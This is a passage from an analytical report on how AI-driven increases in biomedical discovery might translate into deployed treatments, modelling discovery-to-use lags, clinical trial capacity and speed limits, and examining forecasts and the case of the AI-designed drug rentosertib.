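A lognormal distribution with a median of 24 years and a log standard deviation of 0.85 (the standard deviation of the lags' natural logarithms) is a reasonable choice for the medical lags. It puts the middle half of lags between about 14 and 43 years, close to the quartiles of 14 and 44 in Morris and colleagues' table. Under this distribution, about 15% of lags are 10 years or shorter. Suppose there were 100 deployments a year before a tenfold jump in discoveries. Ten years after the jump, 85 deployments a year would come from old discoveries and about 150 from new ones, which is 2.4 times the old rate.

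The last column of the table shows a quicker field, with a median lag of 8 years and the same relative spread.

| Years after a tenfold jump | Share of medical lags this short | Deployment with medical lags | Deployment in a quicker field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 1.3 times the old rate | 3.6 times |
| 10 | 15% | 2.4 times | 6.4 times |
| 20 | 42% | 4.7 times | 8.7 times |
| 30 | 60% | 6.4 times | 9.5 times |
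| 50 | 81% | 8.3 times | 9.9 times |

With medical lags, deployment takes eight and a half years just to double.

If the burst of discovery lasts ten years, about 5% of its eventually useful discoveries are in use when it ends, because the average one is only five years old. Judging the burst at that point would badly underestimate it. The share in use reaches 29% ten years later and about half after another ten. The deployment rate keeps rising for about eight years after the burst, peaking at 3.4 times its old level.

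These figures are probably still too optimistic about medicine. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* notes that the 24-year median ends at the first highly cited study in humans, and that routine use usually comes later. The calculation also assumes that the extra discoveries are as useful as the old ones. If the extra discoveries were half as likely to find a use, deployment after 20 years would be 2.9 times its old rate instead of 4.7. But companies might aim AI at problems where a customer is already waiting, as the Pentagon was in Project Hindsight, and those findings would have shorter lags than average.

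### If early research speeds up

AI might shorten some lags as well as adding discoveries. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, use a simple formula for this:

Total time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration) + non-compressible time

Their example is a three-year biomedical project with 24 months of mental work, 9 months of laboratory work that machines can speed up, and 3 months of biological processes that nothing can speed up. If AI does the mental work 100 times as fast and the laboratory work 25 times as fast, the project takes 3.6 months. The biological processes then take up five-sixths of the project's time, up from a twelfth.

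The same formula applies to McNamee and colleagues' drug timeline, which has 28 years before human trials and 8 more until approval. Making the first part ten times as fast cuts the total from 36 years to about 11.

| Speed of research before trials | Total if trials and review take 8 years | Total if they take 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 36 years | 32 years |
| 2 times as fast | 22 years | 18 years |
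| 10 times as fast | 10.8 years | 6.8 years |
| 100 times as fast | 8.3 years | 4.3 years |

However fast early research becomes, the total can't fall below 8 years unless trials and review speed up too. At today's speeds, doubling the pace of early research saves 14 years, while doubling the pace of trials saves only 4. McNamee and colleagues reasonably conclude that speeding up early research could do more good. But once early research is ten times as fast, another tenfold improvement saves only two and a half years, so speeding up trials becomes more worthwhile.

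Some economists apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) cites Chad Jones's estimate that even infinite automation of all cognitive labour, which accounts for roughly a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50%. The other two-thirds of the work would still need doing, so output could grow to at most 1 ÷ ⅔, or 1.5, times its old level.

The slow part is much smaller in some fields than in others. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that mathematics and other theoretical subjects will speed up most at first, because researchers can check results without long experiments. But even if a theorem is proved sooner, decades may still pass before anyone needs it.

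Shorter lags raise the deployment rate only temporarily. Suppose discoveries keep arriving at the old rate, and each takes exactly 28 years to reach trials and 8 more to reach deployment. If the research before trials suddenly becomes ten times as fast, every discovery already in that stage reaches trials within 2.8 years. Eight years after the speed-up, deployment jumps to ten times its old rate, stays there for 2.8 years and then returns to normal. Patients get each later treatment 25 years sooner, but the number of new treatments per year is the same as before, and only a lasting rise in useful discoveries can keep it higher.

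### Research effort or calendar time

Dividing the 28 years by ten assumes that the wait depends on research effort. On this view, scientists can design a drug for a target once they have done enough work on it, and AI could do that work sooner. McNamee and colleagues' model fits this view because it measures a target's maturity by the number of papers about it.

But the wait may depend on calendar time. Scientists may need an instrument that another field has yet to invent, or the results of a study that follows patients for 15 years. Papers about the target would accumulate in the meantime, but even ten times as many would do little to bring the drug closer.

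Even if effort is what matters, ten times as much of it may not make research ten times as fast. Suppose the literature on a target grows from 7 papers to 1,430 in 25 years. If scientists published ten times as many papers each year, they would reach 1,430 after about 14 years. This saves only 11 years because most of the original papers came near the end, when the field was large. To finish in two and a half years, a tenth of the original time, scientists would also have to build on each other's findings ten times as quickly. Without that, the 36 years to approval would fall to about 25, not 11.

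It is hard to tell from past data whether effort or time matters more, because effort has usually grown over time. Researchers have the same difficulty explaining why technologies get cheaper. Some link the fall in cost to cumulative production, because they think manufacturers learn from experience, while others link it to time, as in Moore's law for computer chips. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out that both patterns can hold at once if cumulative production grows exponentially.

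Sudden changes in production make it easier to separate the effects of production experience and outside technological progress on costs. During the Second World War, American military production surged for reasons that had little to do with its cost. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) used this surge to compare the two effects and found that they contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

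Weapons factories are a loose analogy for drug research. But if half of the 28 years depended on effort and half on calendar time, making the half that depends on effort go ten times as fast would cut the total from 36 years to about 23. AI may eventually allow a better test, if it greatly increases research on some drug targets and not on others.

### If trial places are limited

The calculation so far has assumed that every candidate enters trials as soon as it is ready. Now suppose that a field can start only two trials a year, and that AI raises its supply of candidates from two a year to ten. Eight candidates a year are left over, so 80 are waiting after ten years. If hospitals test them in the order they arrive, the newest will wait 40 years. Because the field still starts only two trials a year, it produces no more new treatments than before.

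How much this matters depends on how many of the waiting candidates would have worked. Suppose one in ten would. Over the ten years, 100 candidates arrive, 10 of which would work, and hospitals can test 20.

| How developers choose what to test | Success rate per trial | Working treatments found | Working treatments still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 2 | 8 |
| Somewhat better than chance | 25% | 5 | 5 |
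| Perfectly | 50% | 10 | 0 |

The queue contains 80 candidates in every row, but with perfect selection none of them is worth testing, so a long queue does not always mean that treatments are being lost.

Agrawal and colleagues include this benefit in their model of research. If each test has a one in ten chance of success, a team needs ten tests on average to get one success. If AI raises the chance to one in four, the team needs four. Their model assumes that the team can run every test it needs. When trial places are fixed, better selection is even more valuable, because it is the only way to get more treatments from the same number of trials.

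Better selection is not enough when good candidates outnumber trial places. If half of the 100 candidates would work, even perfect selection leaves 30 good ones waiting. AI that designs better drugs would then increase the need for trial places.

ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis that gives some evidence of how well AI chooses drug candidates. The analysis covered about two dozen AI-discovered molecules that had reached human trials. In phase I, 80 to 90% passed the safety tests, compared with a historical norm of about half. In phase II, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, which is the usual rate. The sample is small, but if the pattern holds, it would lengthen any queue for phase II. Raising the phase I pass rate from 50% to 85% sends 70% more candidates to phase II, each with the same chance of success there as before.

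Cancer immunotherapy is an example of overcrowding. Many of the newer drugs block PD-1 or PD-L1, proteins that tumours use to avoid attack by immune cells. The number of trials of such drugs rose by 278% between 2016 and 2021, according to *Unraveling the synergy of radiotherapy and immune checkpoint inhibitors in NSCLC*. For melanoma, *A target map of clinical combination therapies in oncology* cites an estimate that researchers could recruit no more than 1,500 patients worldwide for nearly 600 trials. That is enough for five trials of 300 people, or two or three people per trial if they were divided evenly among all of them.

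Developers responded partly by planning smaller trials. *Combinations take centre stage in PD1/PDL1 inhibitor clinical trials* reports that trials testing one of these drugs alone planned to enrol an average of 854 patients in 2014 and 131 in 2020. It suggests developers may have been using biomarkers, such as a protein on the tumour, to pick the patients most likely to benefit, which would reduce how many they needed.

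That explanation looks doubtful for immunotherapy as a whole. The Cancer Research Institute (2026) found that the share of new immunotherapy trials using a biomarker fell from 76% in 2016 to 48% in 2024. A shift towards small, early trials may explain part of the drop in enrolment, but competition for patients probably contributed. Of 322 trials combining immunotherapy with radiotherapy, 12% had stopped or never started, most often because they couldn't recruit enough patients, and 22% had been recruiting for more than two years.

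So candidates may enter trials on time rather than wait in a queue, but then spend years in studies too small to show whether they work.

### Which figures would tell the cases apart

Counting new treatments would reveal little at first. Five years after a tenfold rise in discoveries, the deployment rate would be only 1.3 times its old level if lags stayed the same. It would not have risen at all if trial places were the limit, or if faster early research had sent more candidates into eight-year trials. Differences between these three cases would appear sooner in earlier stages.

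| What to measure | If lags stay the same | If early research speeds up | If trial places run short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a year's discoveries that reach trials within five years | No change | Rises | Falls |
| Wait between a candidate being ready and its first patient | No change | No change | Grows |
| New trials per year | Rise gradually | Jump within a few years | Stay flat |
| New treatments deployed per year | Rise gradually | Stay flat for about eight years, then jump | Stay flat unless selection improves |

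If early research sped up while trial places ran short, the two effects could cancel out and leave the share of discoveries reaching trials within five years unchanged. The queue for trial places would still show up as a longer wait for a first patient.

Measuring the lag backward from new treatments would be especially misleading. Ten years after a tenfold jump in discoveries, the median lag measured this way would have fallen from 24 years to about 9, even if discoveries took just as long as before to become treatments.

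Following each year's discoveries forward avoids this problem but requires an early sign of progress. *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research* uses citations by clinical papers as that sign, and tests it on the discoveries behind the Nobel prizes in medicine from 1995 to 2018. Clinical papers had cited the original publications for all but one of them. This is reassuring, although Nobel-winning work is not typical. If AI also wrote many more clinical papers, citations could rise without more patients being treated, so counting trials would be safer.

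*The clinical trial landscape of bispecific antibodies in non-small cell lung cancer* found 374 trials, as of February 2026, of drugs that bind to two targets at once. Nearly four-fifths had started since 2021. About 63% were early-phase and only 10% were late-phase. The small late-phase share could mean that drugs are getting stuck in early trials, but a recent wave of trials would look much the same if every drug were moving at the normal speed. It would be more informative to know what share of the drugs from each starting year had moved on to a later phase.

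Trials were also getting longer before AI could have had much effect. *Changes in key recruitment performance metrics from 2008–2019* found that industry's phase III trials grew significantly longer over that period, with no significant change in the number of participants. More recently, Bain & Company's *How to Break Through Pharma's Innovation Bottleneck with AI* reported that trial timelines had grown by more than a third in a decade and that over half of trial sites were short of capacity. Longer trials would be evidence of an AI-driven queue only if trial length grew faster than it already was.

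a16z's *Uneven Frontiers* points out that the number of drug candidates has roughly doubled over the past decade while American approvals have stayed at around 50 a year. It concludes that trials and development are the main bottleneck. That may be right, but the number of candidates in development depends on how long they stay there as well as on how many enter. If 1,000 enter each year and stay for 5 years, 5,000 are in development at any time. If they stay for 10 years, 10,000 are. The doubling could therefore come from more discoveries, slower trials or companies taking longer to abandon failures. To find out which, researchers would need to count the candidates that enter and leave each stage every year, and record why they leave.

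## Which stages AI could shorten: arguments and expert judgement

Forecasts of how soon faster research would reach the public differ widely. Some heads of AI companies expect a century of medical progress within a decade, while some computer scientists expect AI's own benefits to take decades to spread. Few on either side doubt that AI will speed up reading, calculating and designing. The two sides disagree mainly about how much experiments, trials and institutions would slow the rest of the process.

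### The case for a compressed century

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known forecast in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects powerful AI to produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. His main reason is that a few discoveries, such as CRISPR, drive much of progress in biology. He thinks enough talented researchers, human or artificial, could make such discoveries ten times as often.

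Amodei accepts that clinical trials are slow, but argues that much of the delay arises because most new drugs barely work and researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Drugs that worked very well would need smaller trials, and regulators would approve them sooner, as they did the COVID-19 vaccines. If each drug took about a year to test and many were tested at once, a decade would leave time for several rounds of testing.

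His forecast depends on faster trials as well as faster research. On McNamee and colleagues' timeline, a drug would still take nearly 11 years to reach patients if only the early research went ten times as fast, so a project begun at the start of the compressed decade would not finish within it. With one-year trials as well, the drug would take under 4 years.

Agrawal and colleagues point out that the heads of AI companies may be too optimistic, and that bold forecasts help them raise money. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't identify a flaw in the argument. The argument's vaccine example is weaker, because high infection rates also helped those trials finish quickly.

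The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse make a similar forecast through a different argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that AI's research capacity is growing hundreds of times faster than the human research workforce. Once AI contributes about as much as humans do, they expect total research effort to surge and produce a century of technological progress in about a decade. Their argument depends on how far extra thinking can make up for slow experiments, and their forecast mainly covers discovery and invention. One of their main worries is that human institutions would not speed up to match, which is close to the sceptics' view.

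OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) makes a more cautious case, calling clinical trials the longest, costliest and most failure-prone part of the bottleneck. It cites an estimate that AI could shorten trials by more than 20% by improving their design, finding eligible patients and spotting safety problems. A 20% cut would remove about 1.7 years from the 8.3-year median that OpenAI gives for innovative drugs.

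OpenAI asks governments to make medical data easier to use, give universities and non-profit laboratories access to advanced AI, and train more scientists to work with it. It also wants more investment in automated laboratories, drug manufacturing and places to run trials, which would help with a shortage of trial capacity. OpenAI sells AI to researchers and would gain from some of these proposals. It asks for faster permits for computing facilities but doesn't list changes to the rules for approving drugs among its reforms.

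OpenAI also cites "Eroom's law", the finding that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research has fallen about 80-fold since 1950. DNA sequencing became a billion times more efficient during this decline. OpenAI takes the decline as a reason to use AI, but it also shows that much better research tools don't guarantee more treatments. AI may do better than those tools if it can predict which drugs will work in people, though so far AI-discovered molecules seem to pass phase II trials at about the usual rate.

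### The case for slow deployment

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between developing AI methods, building products with them, and the spread of those products. They argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, and that AI will take decades to transform the economy even if the methods improve quickly.

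Narayanan and Kapoor draw some of their evidence from about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most rely on decades-old statistical techniques, which they attribute largely to safety concerns. They also describe a tool that the health software company Epic built to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had spotted.

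Their most important point for medicine is that AI can't get all the knowledge it needs from existing data, because some of it requires experiments on people, and societies limit how fast those experiments can expand. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers had to expand their road tests cautiously.

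*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, rejects both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the claim that its progress has strict speed limits. One reason to agree is that factory owners had to rebuild their factories around the electric motor, whereas a capable enough AI could take instructions like a new employee and help with the reorganising. This argument is more convincing for office work than for medicine, because a new drug needs testing in people whether a human or a machine designed it.

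The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, warns against confusing research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change. He estimates that research ideas take 10 to 20 years to become solid laboratory demonstrations, that deployment then typically takes 20 years or more, even for software that costs nothing to copy, and that reshaping the economy takes over 50. In 1987 he attended a talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich, but driverless taxis are still a tiny share of the cars in San Francisco.

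Separating the stages is useful, but Brooks's numbers depend on his choice of dates. For example, he illustrates slow deployment with the operating system Linux, which appeared in 1991 and was adopted by Microsoft in 2012, but Android phones had been running on Linux since 2008, and many web servers for even longer. All of his examples are also technologies that people deployed without AI's help.

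In a survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), who report these figures in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, attribute the later date partly to the need for deployment. However, the 69-year gap doesn't measure deployment, because the people who ran the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. The gap is probably better evidence of how strongly wording affects such forecasts.

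Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by AI's abilities. They think institutions should change, and have founded a research group to study which obstacles hold AI back and how to reform them. According to Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, they use medicine as their example. AI may find drugs faster while trials still take years, so the useful question is whether anyone can redesign the trials.

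This view is easier to defend than a fixed limit of several decades, but harder to test. Whether AI spreads quickly or slowly, supporters of the view can explain the result by how much institutions adapted. To make a testable prediction, they would need to say in advance how fast a particular institution can change.

### Whether more research could slow science down

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that AI could delay discoveries. The number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but scientific progress was steady or slowing by most measures. They compare using AI to produce more papers with adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

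One argument is that scientists can read only so much, so when a field publishes too many papers, its members fall back on the famous ones and new ideas struggle to get noticed. In 1970, about 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel prizes had been published in the previous 20 years, but by 2015 this had fallen to about 50%. Either major discoveries are becoming rarer or scientists are taking longer to recognise them. If scientists are taking longer, a flood of AI-written papers could lengthen the wait before anyone uses a good one.

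AI can also add mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor cite errors in the use of machine learning that affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Another review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found no tool that was ready for doctors to use.

A reader of the essay's copy on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that it describes the AI of July 2025, while the optimists are talking about much better systems. The objection is fair on errors, since better AI should make fewer and could check other people's work, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves suggest. The argument about attention is also weaker if AI can read every paper and pick out the neglected ones. But someone still has to decide which findings deserve an expensive experiment, and more papers make that choice harder unless the selection improves too.

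### What eight biomedical researchers expected

Hebenstreit and colleagues asked working scientists which parts of their research AI could speed up. They divided a project into nine tasks. Eight are mainly mental, such as reviewing the literature, designing experiments, analysing data and getting a paper published. The ninth is carrying out the experiments.

They first collected 20 estimates of AI speed-ups from 16 publications. Some were modest gains of less than three times, and others were much larger gains from highly automated systems. From these they estimated that today's AI could double the speed of both mental and physical work, and that future AI could do mental work 100 times as fast and physical work 25 times as fast. Many of the larger estimates were each measured on a single task under favourable conditions. For example, one system wrote an encyclopaedia-style article in eight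 minutes, while human editors reported taking 10 to 40 hours.

Hebenstreit and colleagues then surveyed eight researchers who had led biomedical studies published in major journals. Their projects had taken an average of 72 months, including 20 months of experiments and nearly 14 months to get the results published. All seven who answered the question about experiment design thought a hundredfold speed-up was too high. Seven of the eight said the same about coming up with hypotheses, and seven thought a 25-fold speed-up was too high for running experiments. They were more open to large speed-ups in ethics approval and writing papers.

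If the three tasks respondents were most sceptical about went only twice as fast, but everything else went 100 times as fast, the average project would still take about 15 months instead of 72. Publication would have to speed up too, which one respondent thought impossible because of peer review and slow replies from co-authors.

The researchers also rated 12 possible limits on acceleration. The table shows the six that at least half of them called major or crucial.

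| Possible limit | Researchers who called it major or crucial |
|---|---|
| The scientific community's ability to absorb new tools | 6 of 8 |
| Need for human ethical judgement | 5 of 8 |
| Biological and physical waiting times | 4 of 8 |
| Quality and availability of data | 4 of 8 |
| Need for humans to be accountable | 4 of 8 |
| How quickly institutions adapt | 4 of 8 |

Nobody rated the first of these as less than a moderate limit. Respondents disagreed much more about biological waiting, which three called crucial and one called insignificant. Their answers probably depend on the project. One respondent had to take blood from 200 people, and another had to see a treatment's effect after three months. A third described spending a year on experiments that optimised the wrong thing, and worried that a robotic laboratory would only waste the money faster.

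Eight people are too few for the exact order to mean much. They also saw the 100-fold and 25-fold estimates before giving their opinions, which may have raised their answers. They were judging the time to a published paper, which in medicine usually comes long before a treatment.

### How much one slow stage matters

Economists have tried to work out what happens when AI speeds up some stages of research but not others. Agrawal and colleagues split research into four stages: finding a question, finding an idea that might answer it, designing something to test, and testing it. They define scientific productivity as the product of the productivity of all four:

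ω = α × β × γ × δ

AI should help most when there are too many possibilities for people to search. Fifty existing ideas can be combined in more than a quadrillion ways, and the number of possible drug molecules is similarly vast. Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgement will still matter for about the next ten years, especially when data are scarce.

They describe each stage as a possible bottleneck, since a very low value for any one of them makes the product low. But multiplication is a forgiving way to combine stages. If AI makes the first three ten times as productive, the total rises a thousandfold even if testing doesn't improve at all. Other ways of combining them give very different answers:

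| How the stages combine | Gain if testing doesn't improve | Gain if testing doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply their productivity | 1,000 times | 2,000 times |
| Add their times, starting with four equal stages | 3.1 times | 5 times |
| Output limited by the slowest stage | None | 2 times |

Multiplication suits a team that can run every test it wants, when AI mainly raises the chance that each step succeeds. Chances can't exceed 100%, so a team that already finds a good question half the time can at most double that rate. Adding times suits a single project that must pass through every stage. The last row suits a field with a fixed number of trial places, if AI doesn't help it choose what to test. Clinical research probably includes all three situations, which may help explain why people reach such different forecasts from similar facts.

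Models of the whole economy disagree as well. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add at most 0.9% to GDP over ten years. He left out any change in how science works because he thought it unlikely within that time, so his estimate doesn't measure the benefit of faster science. Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti modelled automation that spreads gradually through an economy in which slow tasks hold back fast ones. In their model, output was only 4% above its normal path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40.

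### Would better drugs need shorter trials?

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei suggested that clinical trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Teslo replies that Amodei has confused the chance that a drug works with the time needed to find out whether it does. Recruiting 1,000 patients at ten hospitals takes as long for a drug that everybody expects to succeed as for any other.

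Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones and mostly affects women after menopause. Researchers can imitate it well in rats by removing the animals' ovaries, so they have a good idea which drugs will work. About 84% of phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. Yet those trials typically need 10,000 to 16,000 people, last three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development.

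The trials are so large because fractures are uncommon. To tell whether the new drug prevents more fractures than existing treatment does, researchers have to wait until enough participants have broken a bone, however confident they were in the drug beforehand.

Osteoporosis is good evidence against the idea that trials get shorter when success is more likely. But Amodei's essay makes a different argument, that drugs with larger effects need less evidence, and a simple calculation supports it. Suppose 4 in 100 people on an existing drug break a bone over three years. Researchers recruit people at a steady rate, give half of them a new drug, and stop when they have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

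| Share of remaining fractures the new drug prevents | People needed, at 300 recruits a month | Length at 300 recruits a month | Length at 600 recruits a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 15,400 | 4.3 years | 3.0 years |
| Half | 7,100 | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| Three-quarters | 4,300 | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |

The first row is close to the trials Teslo describes, and the last is close to Amodei's single year. So an exceptional drug could have a much shorter phase III trial. But the calculation assumes that the drug protects bones from the first day, and it leaves out the earlier phases, the preparation and the regulator's review. If the drug then becomes the standard treatment and halves the number of fractures, a trial to prove an equally large improvement on it would take about 40% longer.

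### Paperwork, recruitment and waiting

A trial's length comes from several kinds of delay, and AI can help with some much more than others.

**Paperwork** is the easiest stage to shorten. AI can already draft applications and organise data, but Teslo thinks changing the rules would save more time. An American company usually needs clearance from both the FDA and an ethics board before it first tests a drug in people. In Australia, an ethics committee approves most early trials and the company only notifies the regulator, which can still stop an unsafe study. Teslo reports that Australian trials start about twice as fast, but the figure comes from informal interviews with industry leaders.

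RECOVERY, a British trial of COVID-19 treatments, showed that much of this delay can be avoided in an emergency. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020, nine days after researchers drafted the plan. By mid-June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Dexamethasone was already in wide use, though, so doctors knew its side effects, and hospitals were full of suitable patients.

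**Recruitment** can also get faster if AI picks better hospitals and finds eligible patients in medical records. In the osteoporosis example, doubling the number of recruits each month shortens the trial by only about 30%, because the researchers still have to wait for fractures to occur.

**Waiting for the disease to progress** is much harder to avoid. One option is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that predicts how patients will fare. For osteoporosis the obvious choice is bone density, which can change measurably within a year, so a trial might need only a few hundred people. Teslo studied the 12-year effort to qualify bone density for this use and concluded that science wasn't the obstacle. Companies held the trial data separately, nobody had much reason to pay for something all their competitors could use, and the approval process was long and opaque.

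Regulators have reason to be careful with surrogates. In an American trial published in 1990, sodium fluoride raised the density of women's spines by about 35% over four years, but the women taking it broke bones outside the spine about three times as often as those on a placebo. AI could help find better surrogates by comparing old trials, but only if those trials ran long enough to count fractures.

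Small trials also miss rare harms. If none of 300 patients has a particular side effect, it could still affect as many as 1 in 100. With 15,000 patients, the limit is about 1 in 5,000. Researchers can look for rare harms after approval, but patients then take the risk without knowing about it.

**Gaps between phases** shrink with adaptive designs, in which researchers decide in advance how early results will change a trial. They can drop a dose that isn't working, stop early if a drug does very well, or go straight from phase II into phase III. The RECOVERY trial used this approach to test several treatments at once, but its main measure was whether patients were alive after 28 days, so researchers still had to wait 28 days for each patient's outcome. Under any design, showing that a treatment still works after three years takes at least three years.

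Ageing is the extreme case. Suppose a drug cuts deaths by a tenth among 70-year-olds, about 2% of whom die each year. Proving this would take about 150,000 person-years of observation, such as 30,000 people for five years, even if the drug worked immediately. Finding out whether people who start taking it at 45 stay healthy for longer would take decades. Researchers have proposed blood tests of "biological age" as a substitute for these outcomes, but nobody has shown that improving someone's score on them makes that person live longer.

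Long trials also influence which drugs companies try to develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research. The researchers found that the FDA had accepted short-term surrogates for about 92% of approvals in blood cancers and about half in solid tumours, and that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. They estimated that getting a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7 to 23%. AI might therefore bring many new drugs for diseases that allow short trials and few for diseases that require long ones, even if it could design drugs for both equally well.

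Trials also supply the data AI needs to improve. Most AI models for drug development learn from data on cells and animals, which often predict human responses poorly. Teslo therefore wants many more small, early trials, mainly to learn how drugs behave in the body. If she is right, faster early trials would also lead to better drugs, and AI can't make near-certain predictions about its drug candidates until people have run these trials.

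### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have started to change several of these steps. OpenAI notes that the FDA began using AI in its reviews in May 2025. The next month the agency announced vouchers for selected drugs, promising a decision within one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve, but the vouchers don't shorten trials.

In December 2025 the FDA accepted its first AI tool for drug development, AIM-NASH, which helps specialists assess liver samples in trials for a disease linked to obesity. It should make their readings faster and more consistent. Patients in those trials still typically wait a year or more between the first and second samples, because the liver needs time to heal.

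In Britain, rules that took effect in April 2026 give companies a single application for both the regulator and the ethics committee. This removes some of the kind of duplication that Teslo criticises in the United States.

The FDA's decision in February 2026 to normally accept one main trial instead of two affects a larger part of the process. But companies often run the two trials at the same time, so dropping one may reduce the cost and the number of patients needed more than it shortens development. It would still help other drugs reach patients sooner if their trials are waiting for the same hospitals.

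## AI-made findings that have moved toward use, and how fast

A few findings that AI made or sped up are now far enough along to compare with the forecasts. Companies used some of them before publishing them, while others will likely take more than a decade to reach use. The time depends mostly on how much work remained after the finding.

### Rentosertib, from target to phase III

Rentosertib is the best-documented case, because the company behind it, Insilico Medicine, has given dates for nearly every step of its development. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis.

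*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how software chose the drug's target. The software ranked genes using patient tissue data, maps of protein interactions, and the text of papers, grant applications and trial records. The researchers restricted the list to kinases, a family of proteins that drugs can often block, and filtered it for novelty. A kinase called TNIK ranked first. A second program generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. The first molecules bound tightly, but liver enzymes broke them down too fast and they barely dissolved in water, so getting a usable drug took further rounds of design.

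The researchers trained the ranking method on data from before a certain date and tested whether it picked targets that drug companies later took up. The test showed that the method can anticipate the industry's interests, which isn't quite the same as finding targets that work.

Biologists first described TNIK in 1999, and other groups had already published its structure and made molecules that block it. The new idea was to block it in scarred lungs. The table below counts the drug's lag from when Insilico picked the target. Counting from 1999 would add 20 years.

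The early dates come mainly from Insilico Medicine's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September 2026 that the first phase III patient had received the drug or a placebo. The later dates come from the company's own timetable, as reported in Proffitt's (2026) *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*.

| Stage | Dates | Months | Share of total |
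|---|---|---|---|
| Target to chosen molecule | Aug 2019 – Feb 2021 | 18 | 14% |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Feb 2021 – Nov 2021 | 9 | 7% |
| First human dose to first phase II patient | Nov 2021 – Apr 2023 | 17 | 13% |
| Phase IIa | Apr 2023 – Aug 2024 | 16 | 12% |
| Gap before phase III | Aug 2024 – Sept 2026 | 25 | 19% |
| Phase III (planned) | Sept 2026 – Dec 2029 | 39 | 29% |
| Application and review (planned) | Dec 2029 – Sept 2030 | 9 | 7% |

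The start date is uncertain by a few months. Insilico says it chose the molecule 18 months after identifying the target, which would put the identification in August 2019, but its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, dates it to the end of that year.

Rentosertib would take about 11 years in total if everything goes well. The trial's lead investigator expects approval three to four years from September 2026, which puts the company's date at the slow end of that range. Ordinary drugs take 10 to 15 years from target to approval, including a median of 8.3 years in clinical development, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. Rentosertib would take 8.8 years from its first human dose to approval, so its clinical development would be no faster than usual.

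AI mainly shortened the stage in the first row. Insilico Medicine compares its average of 12 to 18 months with a typical 2.5 to 4 years, while Zhavoronkov has given the usual time as 4.5 years. Rentosertib's 18 months would therefore have saved one to three years. Zhavoronkov told reporters that once a company has a candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Even if the software had found both the target and the molecule immediately, the total would still be more than nine and a half years.

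The gap between phase IIa and phase III was seven months longer than the search for the target and the molecule. After phase IIa, Insilico was still recruiting for a second phase IIa trial, in the United States, and planned to ask regulators about a phase IIb, so it spent part of the gap deciding what to do next, a delay that faster molecule design does not shorten.

Recruiting patients is the longest remaining step, expected to take 26 of the 39 months. The phase III trial needs 320 patients, each taking the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and Insilico expects to enrol the last one in November 2028. About 50 hospitals are taking part, so each would enrol roughly one patient every four months. Doubling that rate would save 13 months, slightly more than the lowest estimate of the time AI saved at the start.

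Rentosertib may also fail. The phase IIa trial gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy that sells AI services to drug companies, reports that patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the likely range for the average gain was 11 to 186 millilitres. Only 67% of the highest-dose group finished the treatment, compared with 88% on placebo, and seven patients in the trial stopped because of liver problems. Two other drugs for the disease, pamrevlumab and zinpentraxin alfa, did well in phase II and then failed in phase III.

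### Other drugs in late trials

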